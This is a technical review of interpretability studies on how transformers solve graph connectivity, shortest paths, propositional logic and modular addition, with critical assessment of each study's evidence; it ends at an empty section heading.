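Ye, Fu and colleagues studied connectivity in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* and a later version, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They gave random 20-node graphs to a two-layer transformer. The edges had no direction, and each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. For every pair of nodes, the model had to decide whether a path joined them.

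After training on a billion graphs, the model got every pair right on almost every new graph of this kind. But it failed almost completely on two simple graphs, one made of two separate chains of ten nodes and the other of two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node links directly to every other). Adding layers and changing the training settings did not help.

The natural reference algorithm uses the adjacency matrix A, which has a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Each entry of Aᵏ, the product of k copies of A, counts the k-step walks between two nodes, where a step may stay in place. The entry is therefore positive exactly when the nodes are at most k edges apart. In the chain 1–2–3–4, the entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 0 in A² and 1 in A³. Once k reaches the graph's diameter, the largest distance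 between any two connected nodes, Aᵏ correctly shows whether each pair is connected.

### How each layer triples the distance

To see whether a transformer can compute these powers, Ye and colleagues used a simplified model, the disentangled transformer. It appends each layer's output as new columns instead of adding it to the residual stream, so every contribution stays separate. It has no MLPs, and each layer has a single weight matrix W.

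For a graph with n nodes, the state h starts as [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each layer appends

(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h.

At the end, the model adds up all the n × n blocks of its state. A positive entry means "connected".

Suppose W is the identity. Then h hᵀ = I + A², so the first layer appends (I + A²)/n and (A + A³)/n, and the model can now detect paths of three edges. An entry of h hᵀ is positive when the neighbourhoods of its two nodes overlap, which can happen when the nodes are two edges apart. Multiplying by h then adds the second node's neighbours, one edge further away. The next layer does the same with neighbourhoods that extend three edges, so it reaches nine edges, and L layers reach 3^L. This resembles merging reachable sets, except that the model receives the first neighbourhoods as input.

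Ye and colleagues also proved that this is the limit when the weights are non-negative. On large enough graphs, any such model with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of only nine, so two layers are enough for both graphs that the trained transformer got wrong, and its failure must come from what it learned.

### An algorithmic part and a degree-counting part

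The names of the nodes are arbitrary, and this restricts the weights. Suppose that renaming the nodes changes each layer's output only by the same renaming. The weight that links name 3 to name 7 must then equal the weight that links name 5 to name 2. Ye and colleagues proved that, if the weights are also non-negative, each n × n block of W must have the form

p·I + q·J,

where J is a matrix of 1s and p and q are two numbers for that block.

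The p·I part multiplies neighbourhoods together as described above, so it builds powers of A. The q·J part uses node degrees instead. The entry of A J A for nodes i and j is dᵢ·dⱼ, whether or not a path joins them, where dᵢ is the degree of node i (its number of neighbours plus one for itself). In deeper layers this part also uses counts of longer walks, which are still totals for each node.

The task has the required symmetry, but the layers of a trained network need not all have it. Ye and colleagues therefore trained models from random weights without imposing the symmetry, and the weights still came close to this form.

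### Two clusters with no link

Node degrees are often enough to tell whether a path connects two nodes. Take a graph with a clique of six nodes and two nodes with no edges to others, and count each node as its own neighbor. The product of degrees is 36 for two clique nodes, 6 for a clique node and a lone node, and 1 for the two lone nodes. The rule "connected if the product is above 10" is right for all 28 pairs. Random graphs tend to be similar, with most high-degree nodes in one large component.

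In a graph made of two separate four-node cliques, every node has degree 4, so the product is 16 for every pair. The same rule wrongly classifies all 16 pairs between the cliques as connected, and no other cut-off can separate them from the pairs within a clique.

We can run the same graph through a one-layer disentangled transformer, first with W as the identity and then with 0.1·J added to the block of W that compares A with itself.

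| Pair of different nodes | Algorithmic part only | With 0.1·J added |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | 3.625 | 4.625 |
| In different cliques | 0 | 1 |

The algorithmic part alone gives two nodes in different cliques a score of exactly 0, because no power of A contains a walk between them. The small degree term makes the score positive, which means "connected".

### How the training graphs decide which part wins

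Gradient descent strengthens or weakens the degree-counting part depending on the training graphs. Let φ be the probability of a connection that the model assigns to a pair, and let D be how fast the pair's score rises as the degree-counting part grows. The derivative of the loss with respect to that growth is proportional to the average over training graphs of

Σ D over unconnected pairs − Σ ((1 − φ)/φ) · D over connected pairs.

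When this is positive, training shrinks the degree-counting part, and when it is negative, training enlarges it.

An unconnected pair has weight 1 in this formula. A connected pair has weight 9 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and weight 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Early in training most probabilities are low, so the connected pairs dominate and both parts of the weights grow. Once the model gives the easy connections high probabilities, the unconnected pairs matter more and the degree-counting part should shrink.

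Connected pairs more than 3^L edges apart can prevent this. The algorithmic part always gives them a score of 0, so their weight in the formula stays very large, and only the degree-counting part can raise their scores. If the training data contains too many such pairs, the model keeps using the degree-counting shortcut.

The theorem behind this account shows that the degree-counting part vanishes if the sum over unconnected pairs outweighs the other sum at the end of training. It does not show which collections of random graphs meet that condition, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect occurs in practice.

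### Choosing graphs that the model can solve

In the first experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes each. They measured the share of the weights that belonged to the algorithmic part and to the other part, roughly as a share of the sum of the squared weights. Both parts grew for about the first 200 of the 10,000 training steps, then the algorithmic part kept growing while the other shrank. When they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the limit for one layer, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%.

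A stricter limit did not work as well. Models trained on diameters up to 2 solved the shorter pairs of test chains but not the longer ones, while models trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with both. The training data needs examples at the edge of what the model can compute, but few beyond it. When Ye and colleagues mixed in graphs with larger diameters, models still solved the two-chain test perfectly as long as the algorithmic share stayed above roughly 90%.

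The ordinary two-layer transformer also improved when trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It solved the two chains of ten nodes that the first model had failed on, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* reports better results on the two cliques as well. The proof about the two parts does not cover ordinary transformers. The evidence that they count degrees is that they fail on the same graphs and improve with the same change in training data.

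### What the weights reveal that test scores don't

There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs with 20 nodes, so even a billion tests cover almost none of them. If the tests use random graphs like those in training, a model that relies on node degrees can score as well as one that computes powers of the adjacency matrix. Tests on cliques can distinguish the two models, but the tester has to think to include them.

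Examining the weights can prove that the model never connects two separate components in any graph. This holds if the weights are non-negative and the degree-counting part is zero, because every block of the model's state is then a sum of powers of A. The weights also show that the two methods coexist in one network, while a test score only measures whether their combined answer is right.

The algorithmic share of the weights is a cruder measure than this. In the example with two cliques of four nodes, that share is 92%, higher than the share at which the trained models were perfect, but the model gets every pair across the cliques wrong. The trained models were tested on chains, which are easier because their nodes have lower degrees. With the same weights, pairs across two chains of four nodes score at most 0.41, compared with 1 for pairs across the cliques.

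If every positive score meant "connected", even a score of 0.41 would. The trained models that kept a degree-counting part and still made no mistakes must therefore do something the theory excludes, such as using negative weights or a cut-off above zero. A direct test would be to delete the degree-counting part from a trained model and see whether its mistakes on cliques disappear. Ye and colleagues instead compared models with different algorithmic shares and found that accuracy over pairs of nodes rose linearly with that share.

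### Shortest paths in two layers

Finding a shortest path seems to need more search than checking connectivity, since the model has to choose among several routes. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (*Spectral Journey*, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths on connected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. The model read a shuffled list of edges, with a marker token after each edge, followed by a start node and a target node. It then wrote the path one node at a time.

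The two-layer model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs that were not in the training data. One-layer models could not learn the task. The longest paths had nine edges, too many for two layers to trace back from the target one edge at a time. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of such a traversal.

They looked instead at what the second layer attends to. One head attends to the markers of edges that contain the current node, and another to the markers of edges that contain the target. In the model with four heads, the first head's attention, scaled to a maximum of 1, averaged 0.75 on edges at the current node and 0.03 on other edges. The second head's averaged 0.87 on edges at the target and 0.04 on other edges. This suggested that the first layer gives each edge a position in some space, and that the second layer compares the positions of the edges at the two ends of the route.

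### Distances from the line graph

Spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvectors of their matrices, offers one way to compute such positions. Since the model seems to compare edges, Cohen and colleagues used the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. For the chain 1–2–3–4–5, the line graph is the chain 12–23–34–45, where 12 stands for the edge between 1 and 2.

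The normalised Laplacian of a graph is

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where A is the adjacency matrix, this time with 0s on the diagonal, and D is a matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one per node, that L only rescales, so that Lv = λv. When the eigenvalue λ is small, linked nodes tend to have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector reflects only the degrees. The next eigenvector, called the Fiedler vector, spreads the nodes out along the graph's main division. Since these first eigenvectors encode a node's overall position, engineers also use them as inputs to some graph transformers, as *A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

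In the example, the Fiedler vector gives edge 12 the number 0.58, edge 23 the number 0.41, edge 34 the number −0.41 and edge 45 the number −0.58. Cohen and colleagues turned such numbers into a path-finding procedure, Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Give each edge its numbers from the first one or more eigenvectors after the trivial one.
2. Measure the distance from every edge at the current node to every edge at the target.
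3. Follow the edge at the current node that has the smallest distance, and repeat from the next node.

Suppose the path starts at node 3 and the target is node 5, whose only edge is 45. Edge 23 is 0.99 away from edge 45 and edge 34 is 0.17 away, so the procedure takes edge 34 to node 4. There, edge 45 has distance 0 and leads to the target. The procedure never explores a route or keeps a list of visited nodes.

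The procedure found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and the others needed more eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues count how many eigenvectors each graph needed, which suggests that they chose the number separately for each graph by checking the answer. If so, 99.32% is the success rate when several attempts are allowed, and a version with a fixed number of eigenvectors would do worse.

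### Correlation without intervention

The main evidence that the model uses such distances is that they correlate with the distances between its edge markers after the first layer. For each graph, Cohen and colleagues shuffled and relabelled the input 100 times and averaged the distances between the markers. In the model with four heads, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances from the eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues used the four main directions of variation in the activations and four eigenvectors because this combination gave the best match on a related measure.

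The averaging matters because a marker can contain information only about edges listed before it. The first edge's marker has no information about the rest of the graph, so it can't encode where that edge sits in the graph. The second layer receives only the markers from a single ordering, and these may resemble the eigenvectors less than an average over 100 orderings does.

Simpler information could also produce much of the correlation. If the markers in the chain of five nodes recorded only whether two edges share an endpoint, their distances would still have a correlation of 0.83 with those from the Fiedler vector. One small chain can't show how much this matters in the actual test graphs, which would take a comparison with such a simple embedding. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) analyses how similar spectral patterns arise in Node2Vec, a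 method that learns a vector for each node, when it trains only on direct neighbours. A network could therefore have a spectral pattern without having learned it to find paths.

The procedure's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses it, since any correct shortest-path algorithm would match the model's answers about as often. A better test would use graphs with several shortest paths, where the model typically gives one of them more than half of the probability. If the procedure predicted which path that is, or where the model makes mistakes, that would be evidence for this procedure in particular.

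Cohen and colleagues did make one successful prediction. They expected the model to need a vector of more than 45 numbers at each position, because a graph with ten nodes can have 45 edges. Models with 64 or more numbers learned the task, and a model with 32 did not. The smaller model did learn when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the limit was 35. But many other methods that keep the edges separate might need vectors as large, and the extracted procedure usually needs only one number per edge.

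The study varies the size of the model and the graphs but never changes the activations, so it shows that information resembling these distances is present, but not that the model uses it. A clear test would be to take an edge that leads away from the target and move its marker's activations close to those of an edge at the target. If the model compares distances, it should then take the wrong edge.

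## Propositional reasoning inside pretrained language models

The networks in the last four sections learned a single task from scratch. A pretrained language model gains some ability to reason while learning to predict ordinary text. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied how three such models begin to solve a short logic problem. They changed the models' activations, which the shortest-path study did not do.

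A typical problem is "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is C?" The rule about D and E is a distraction. Each model received a few solved examples and then had to write a short proof, in this case "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

Hong and colleagues focused on the first token of the proof, "A". To produce it, a model must work out, without writing anything down, that the question concerns the first rule and that A is the true condition in that rule. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, this token was already wrong.

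On problems where the first rule always contained "or", Mistral-7B was right about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B, which also had to handle "and", scored 86%. Questions about E, whose rule has only one condition, were much easier, at least for Mistral, which got 96% of them right.

### Changing only the question

If the question becomes "What is E?", the proof should start with D instead of A. Everything before the question stays the same. The researchers ran a model on the question about C, used activation patching to insert one attention head's output from the question about E, and measured how far the model's preference moved from A to D:

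score = (Δ_patched − Δ_C) / (Δ_E − Δ_C).

Here Δ is the model's output score for D minus its score for A, averaged over prompts. A result of 0 means the head's output made no difference, and 1 means it changed the preference completely.

A few attention heads had large effects. The MLPs mostly scored below 0.1, apart from the one in the first layer, which seems to refine each token's representation.

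The researchers then patched the parts of each head separately. A head's query and keys determine where it attends, and its values are the information it copies from there. If patching the query has an effect, the question influences where the head attends. If only patching the values has an effect, the head attends to the same place for both questions and copies different information.

These results and the attention patterns suggested four families of heads, which together contain 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B. The last column gives the average attention of one representative head per family, excluding attention to the solved examples.

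| Step | Heads | Layers | What the heads attend to | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the rule | 4 | 19–23 | From the C in the question to the C in "A or B implies C" | over 85% |
| Move it | 3 | 20–24 | From the end of the prompt to the C in the question | about 50% |
| Process the facts | 4 | 24–26 | From the end of the prompt to "A is true" | about 60% |
| Decide | 2 | 28–30 | From the end of the prompt to the token A | about 80% |

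The moving heads were the only ones whose values mattered but whose queries did not. They attend to whichever variable is in the question and pass on what the locating heads have stored there.

The steps are less separate in the models' layers than the heads' names imply. The first moving head is in layer 20, before three of the four locating heads, so it can't move information from those three. In Mistral, one head belongs to two families. It locates the rule when it acts at the variable in the question, and processes facts when it acts at the end of the prompt. Both models also reuse locating and decision heads later in the proof to choose which rule to write down.

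Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning lazy because the circuit becomes active only after the model has processed the question. But swapping the question can't reveal any computation before it, because both prompts are identical up to the question and these models process text from left to right, so the activations up to that point are identical too.

### Changing only the rules or the facts

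Reversing the two rules gives "D implies E. A or B implies C." This leaves the answer unchanged but changes where a locating head should attend, so researchers can test that step separately.

If every word, letter and full stop is one token, C is the fifth token of the original rules and E is the ninth. In the reversed rules, C is the ninth. If we run the model on the original prompt but replace a locating head's keys with those from the reversed prompt, the head's query will still match C's key, which is now in ninth place. The value in that place is still E's, so the head copies information about the wrong rule, and the model's output should shift towards D.

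This happened in Gemma-2-9B, where the strongest effects came from keys that three of the four locating heads use. Another came from a head in layer 17 that is not among the 13. The same test on Mistral found its locating heads and a weaker group in layer 15 that the question swap had missed. So the published circuits leave out some heads that do the same job.

A third test swaps the facts to "A is false. B is true," so the proof should start with B. In Mistral, only one group of keys in the facts had a clear effect when patched, with a score of 0.34, and two of the three fact-processing heads use it. Patching the decision heads' keys did little, but patching their queries at the end of the prompt had an effect of up to about 0.28. Earlier heads pass on information that determines where the decision heads attend, so the decision heads don't seem to read the truth values themselves.

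For Gemma-2-27B, the researchers also replaced "or" with "and". The proof should then begin "B is false", since one false condition is enough to leave C undetermined. Two heads in layer 23 attended to the words "and" and "or" and influenced how the proof began. The researchers found no such heads in the 9B model, but they had tested it only on "or" problems, where it had no operators to tell apart. The larger model's steps also formed less of a chain, because some of its fact-processing heads affected the output directly rather than through the decision heads.

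### Are the 13 heads enough?

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the researchers fixed every attention head outside it to its activations from the prompt with the other question. Only the circuit's heads could then respond to the real question from that point in the prompt onwards. The table shows the model's preference for the right answer as a share of its normal preference. With every head fixed, the share is −1 because the model answers the other question.

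| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Without locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Without moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit restores nearly all of the preference, and it needs all four families to do so. But this tests whether the heads pick the right rule more than whether they reason about its conditions. The score compares A with D, so a circuit that found the first rule and then raised A and B equally would also score well. The fixed heads can also help with the facts, which are the same in both prompts. The researchers left the MLPs free, so anything the MLPs do with the heads' outputs also counts towards the circuit's success.

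### A small model that mixes the steps

Hong and colleagues had expected less separation between the steps because they had also trained small transformers on the task. These had attention heads but no MLPs, and their problems contained longer chains of rules. The smallest one to reach 100% accuracy, counting a proof as correct only if every token was right, had three layers with three heads each. It was far more reliable than the language models, even though its problems were longer.

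The model's method depends on the kind of rule the question is about. At the variable in the question, the second layer writes a signal along one direction, positive for the chain without an operator and negative for the chain with "and" or "or".

When the signal is positive, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on that variable and copies the answer from there. The answer is already present in the second layer, where a probe could read it with over 97% accuracy. When the signal is negative, the third layer puts less than 5% of its attention on that variable and most of the rest on the rules and facts.

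The researchers confirmed the signal's role by changing it. They averaged the second layer's output on questions about the chain without an operator, then subtracted that average on 500 such questions. The model then consistently gave the first token of the proof for the other chain. Adding the signal on questions about the chain with an operator moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the variable in the question, but in more than 90% of cases the model did not give the other chain's answer. This makes sense if the first two layers had not computed that answer.

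For the chain with an operator, the small model seems to work in a different order from the language models. On an "or" problem, a probe for the answer in the second layer always returned a true variable (A or D in our example), but not always one from the right chain. The third layer identifies the conditions of the relevant rule, A and B, and the answer is A, the variable in both pairs. The language models apparently narrow the choice to A and B first and then select the true one, which is also A.

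The small model's order is only partly established. Hong and colleagues say they have not fully validated the matching in the third layer, but they showed that the second layer matters at the position where the answer begins. Replacing its activations there with those from a prompt with the opposite operator lowered accuracy from 100% to 71%.

The contrast between separate and mixed steps is also weaker than it looks, because the models were studied with different methods. Probes revealed the partial answers in the small model, but the analysis of the language models relied mostly on attention patterns and patching, which could easily miss a partial answer in the residual stream.

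### Eleven rules in four models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that hold across more kinds of logic. Their dataset, PropLogic-MI, covers 11 rules, including De Morgan's laws and double negation. In its format, our example would state that A is true, B is false and C is "A or B", and the model would complete "C is" with "True" or "False". The problems contain no distracting rule, so the model doesn't need to locate the right one. About half of them take two steps, so the model must first work out an intermediate value.

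Each problem has a corrupted version with the opposite answer, usually because one fact has changed. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model got both versions right. They wrote every problem in two orders, one with the facts before the logical expression and one with the facts after it.

| Model | Accuracy, facts first | Both versions right | Accuracy, expression first | Both versions right |
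|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

This selection makes patching easier to interpret, but it limits the findings to successful cases. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses.

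To find out which layers use each part of the prompt, the researchers replaced that part's activations in one layer at a time with an average over the whole prompt. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. The sequence was the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

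Chen and colleagues next patched single tokens from the correct prompt into the corrupted one. When the prompt gave the facts first, patching had the largest effect at the truth values in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the question in late layers. They conclude that information gathers at such boundary tokens.

Two of these three peaks are nearly inevitable. When the prompts differ only in one truth value, restoring that token before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the correct one. Near the output, the final position has to contain the answer because the model makes its prediction there. The peak at the end of the expression is the informative one, but the reversed order can't confirm it. In that order, the facts come after the expression and can't affect the model's activations there, so the effect at the end of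 the expression is necessarily zero.

The stages also overlap. The truth values still had some effect in late layers, and this effect tended to be larger for rules that were harder for the model, with an average correlation of 0.45. Models may use the facts again after the stage that supposedly processes them.

Chen and colleagues sorted important heads into three types: splitting heads that attend to boundaries, transmission heads that gather information within one part of the prompt, and fact-retrieval heads that attend to truth values. They scored each head's attention pattern for all three types and assigned the type with the highest score. Every important head therefore gets one of these labels, whatever it does, so finding all three types in every model is weak evidence that the types are real.

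Removing heads is a better test. In Qwen3-8B, with the facts first, removing the top eight heads of each type lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 74.6%, and removing the top 64 of each lowered it to 52.2%, about chance. Removing heads from outside the three groups had little effect in the Qwen models but was also very damaging in Mistral. Llama's accuracy started at only 60.2% and fell to about 55% almost regardless of which type or how many heads the researchers removed, as would happen if the model always gave the same answer.

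### When the model writes out its steps

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that write out a chain of deductions. They used breadth-first search, which tries everything one step away before going further, as the reference algorithm. They looked for attention heads that read facts, match the conditions of rules and select the next premise or rule. To find heads that control the order of the search, they compared prompts containing examples solved by breadth-first search with prompts containing examples solved by depth-first search.

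Removing the heads for facts, premises and rules, about 3% of all heads, reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero in every model tested. Removing the same number of random heads reduced it much less. This result doesn't show whether the models depend on the heads linked to search order, because those weren't removed.

Removing the heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than removing random heads did, so the heads were not specific to logic. Some had several roles, such as three in Llama-3.1-8B that read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. This makes it hard to assign each head a single operation.

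### Syllogisms and prior beliefs

A syllogism derives a conclusion from two premises, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Medium predicts the final C by correcting an earlier error. Early attention heads repeat the first premise and favour B as the last word. A head in layer 11 then suppresses B, which appears in both premises, and later heads carry C to the final position.

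For syllogisms with letters, this circuit was necessary and sufficient. With real words it was still necessary, but it was not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Heads outside the circuit evidently influenced those answers.

Changing the subject, such as "pilots", shouldn't affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". The average preference stayed the same with letters but fell by 0.66 with real words. This effect varied so much (standard deviation 1.27) that it must have been absent or reversed in many cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining knowledge that interferes with the circuit.

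Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer here, but it isn't a rule of inference. "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C" is invalid, yet it also repeats B, so the same mechanism might well favour C. The researchers tested the circuit only on 15 valid forms of syllogism, so we can't tell from their results whether the model distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Logical operations or a route for information

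The four families of heads probably form a route that carries information about the question to the relevant rule, then to the facts and finally to the answer. The model fails if any one of these links is missing. There is also evidence that the route involves logic, since changing the truth values or the operator changes the answer through particular heads.

But we can't infer what each part computes from the route alone. The measured output is a letter, and to choose A the model must find a true condition of the right rule. It can do this without deriving that C is true, which it outputs only at the end of its proof. None of these studies compared the intermediate results with those of a logic program, as Palumbo and colleagues did for 2-SAT, or tested them with interchange interventions, as Li and colleagues did for the smaller GPT-2 model.

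The question swap doesn't show whether the moving heads carry only the identity of the rule or already carry the answer, A. The facts are the same in both prompts, so either would have the same effect.

An experiment that changes the question and the facts together could test whether the moving heads carry only the identity of the rule or the result of processing the facts. The base prompt would be the original one with the question "What is E?", so its answer starts with D. The source prompt would ask about C, with A false and B true, so its answer starts with B. The experiment would then insert the outputs of the source's moving heads into the base. If these outputs carry only the identity of the rule, the later heads should apply it to the base's facts, and the model should answer A, which neither prompt produces. If the model answers B, the moving heads already carried the result of processing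 the facts, and the order of the four steps is wrong.

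## Clock arithmetic: one task and several possible algorithms

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock does this with modulus 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Networks that learn modular addition often store the numbers as points on a circle. Several algorithms can start from this circle, so finding it in a network doesn't show that the network adds by turning around the circle, as a clock hand does.

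### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that it follows this algorithm:

1. Turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w = 2πk/113 puts consecutive numbers k/113 of a full turn apart. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
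2. Add the angles on each circle with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)) on every circle, add up the five results and choose the c with the largest total.

On an ordinary clock, with modulus 12 and a single circle, consecutive numbers are 30° apart. To add 10 and 3, the algorithm starts with the points at 300° and 90°, which are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give 0.5·0 − (−0.87)·1 = 0.87 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.87)·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 for the sine. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and the opposite number, 7, scores −1.

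With modulus 113 and only one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. Several circles help because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

The sum of cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). Removing everything except these directions halved the original loss. The network depends on these directions, but an algorithm that computes slightly different values along them could pass the same tests.

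### Finding the right slice of pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes such an algorithm. It starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the answer. Other pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 0 and 1 the midpoint is also at 15°, while for 6 and 7 it is on the opposite side, at 195°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to find which pair contains the midpoint.

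Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer for both slices, since 30° and 390° are the same direction. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For the midpoint (x, y), it computes |x| − |y| = 0.18 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27°, and the nearest number on the clock is 1.

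The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for the neighbours 0 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for opposite numbers. One circle therefore can't distinguish 1 and 7 from 2 and 8, because both midpoints are at the centre even though the answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by combining circles on which different pairs are opposite.

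### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which meant it could only add the two numbers' vectors before the MLP. Both represented numbers as points on circles and both answered correctly, so to tell their algorithms apart, the researchers needed measurements that depend on how the network combines the numbers.

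Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to a small change in the first number's vector and to the same change in the second's. If the score depends only on the midpoint of the two vectors, the two effects are identical and the measure is 100%. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one number's vector depends on the other number, so the two effects generally differ.

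Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies across all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in the pizza formula, and closer to 1 if the score depends little on the difference.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
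| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. Since a formula for the wrong algorithm can explain that much, a high figure is much more convincing when the other formula explains less of the variance in the same network.

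The researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task met the criterion for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves that the researchers left for later study.

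### A dispute about the clock

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm and that the pure clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as clock and pizza, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the neurons' inputs. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, rather than the ring they would form if attention had already added the angles. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the inputs' variance. The clock network's neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza.

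The disc is good evidence against the idea that attention alone adds the angles. It is weaker evidence against Nanda's account, in which attention and the MLP add them jointly, because the MLP could still turn the disc into a ring. A shared disc also doesn't by itself explain why gradient symmetricity is 99% in one network and 33% in the other. The networks may share one stage of the computation and differ in another. If so, the number of algorithms depends on how finely we divide the steps.

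### A match that depends on rounding

Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda's explanation with the same axioms they used for 2-SAT. The algorithm's second step produces ten numbers, the cosine and sine of w(a+b) for each of the five frequencies w. A network never produces exactly these numbers, so the researchers needed a rule for when two sets of ten numbers count as equal.

Under their main rule, two states are equal if they have the same effect on everything that follows, both in the algorithm and in the network. With this rule, the network matched the algorithm on all of the roughly 8,900 test pairs, so the reported error of 0.000335 is only an upper confidence limit. When they instead rounded the ten numbers to one decimal, the error was 1, meaning total failure.

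The failure is less serious than it sounds, because a pair matches only if each of the ten numbers rounds to the same tenth as its counterpart. Even if each number did so half the time, independently, only about one pair in a thousand would match. In Nanda's analysis, the cosines and sines explained 93% to 98% of the variance along the ten directions. That leaves typical errors of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, at least as large as the rounding step. If the maps that Palumbo and colleagues learned fit about as well, we should expect nearly every pair to fail, even though the network computes roughly the right quantities.

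The perfect match under the main rule can't show which of the two algorithms the network runs. On a single circle, the pizza's second step gives a shorter vector than the clock's but in nearly the same direction, so both usually lead to the same answer. If the rest of the network also gave the same answer for both vectors, the rule would count them as equal. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping states by their effects limits what the axioms can check inside the network. The average error of each number would have been more informative than either result.

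### Circles for months and weekdays

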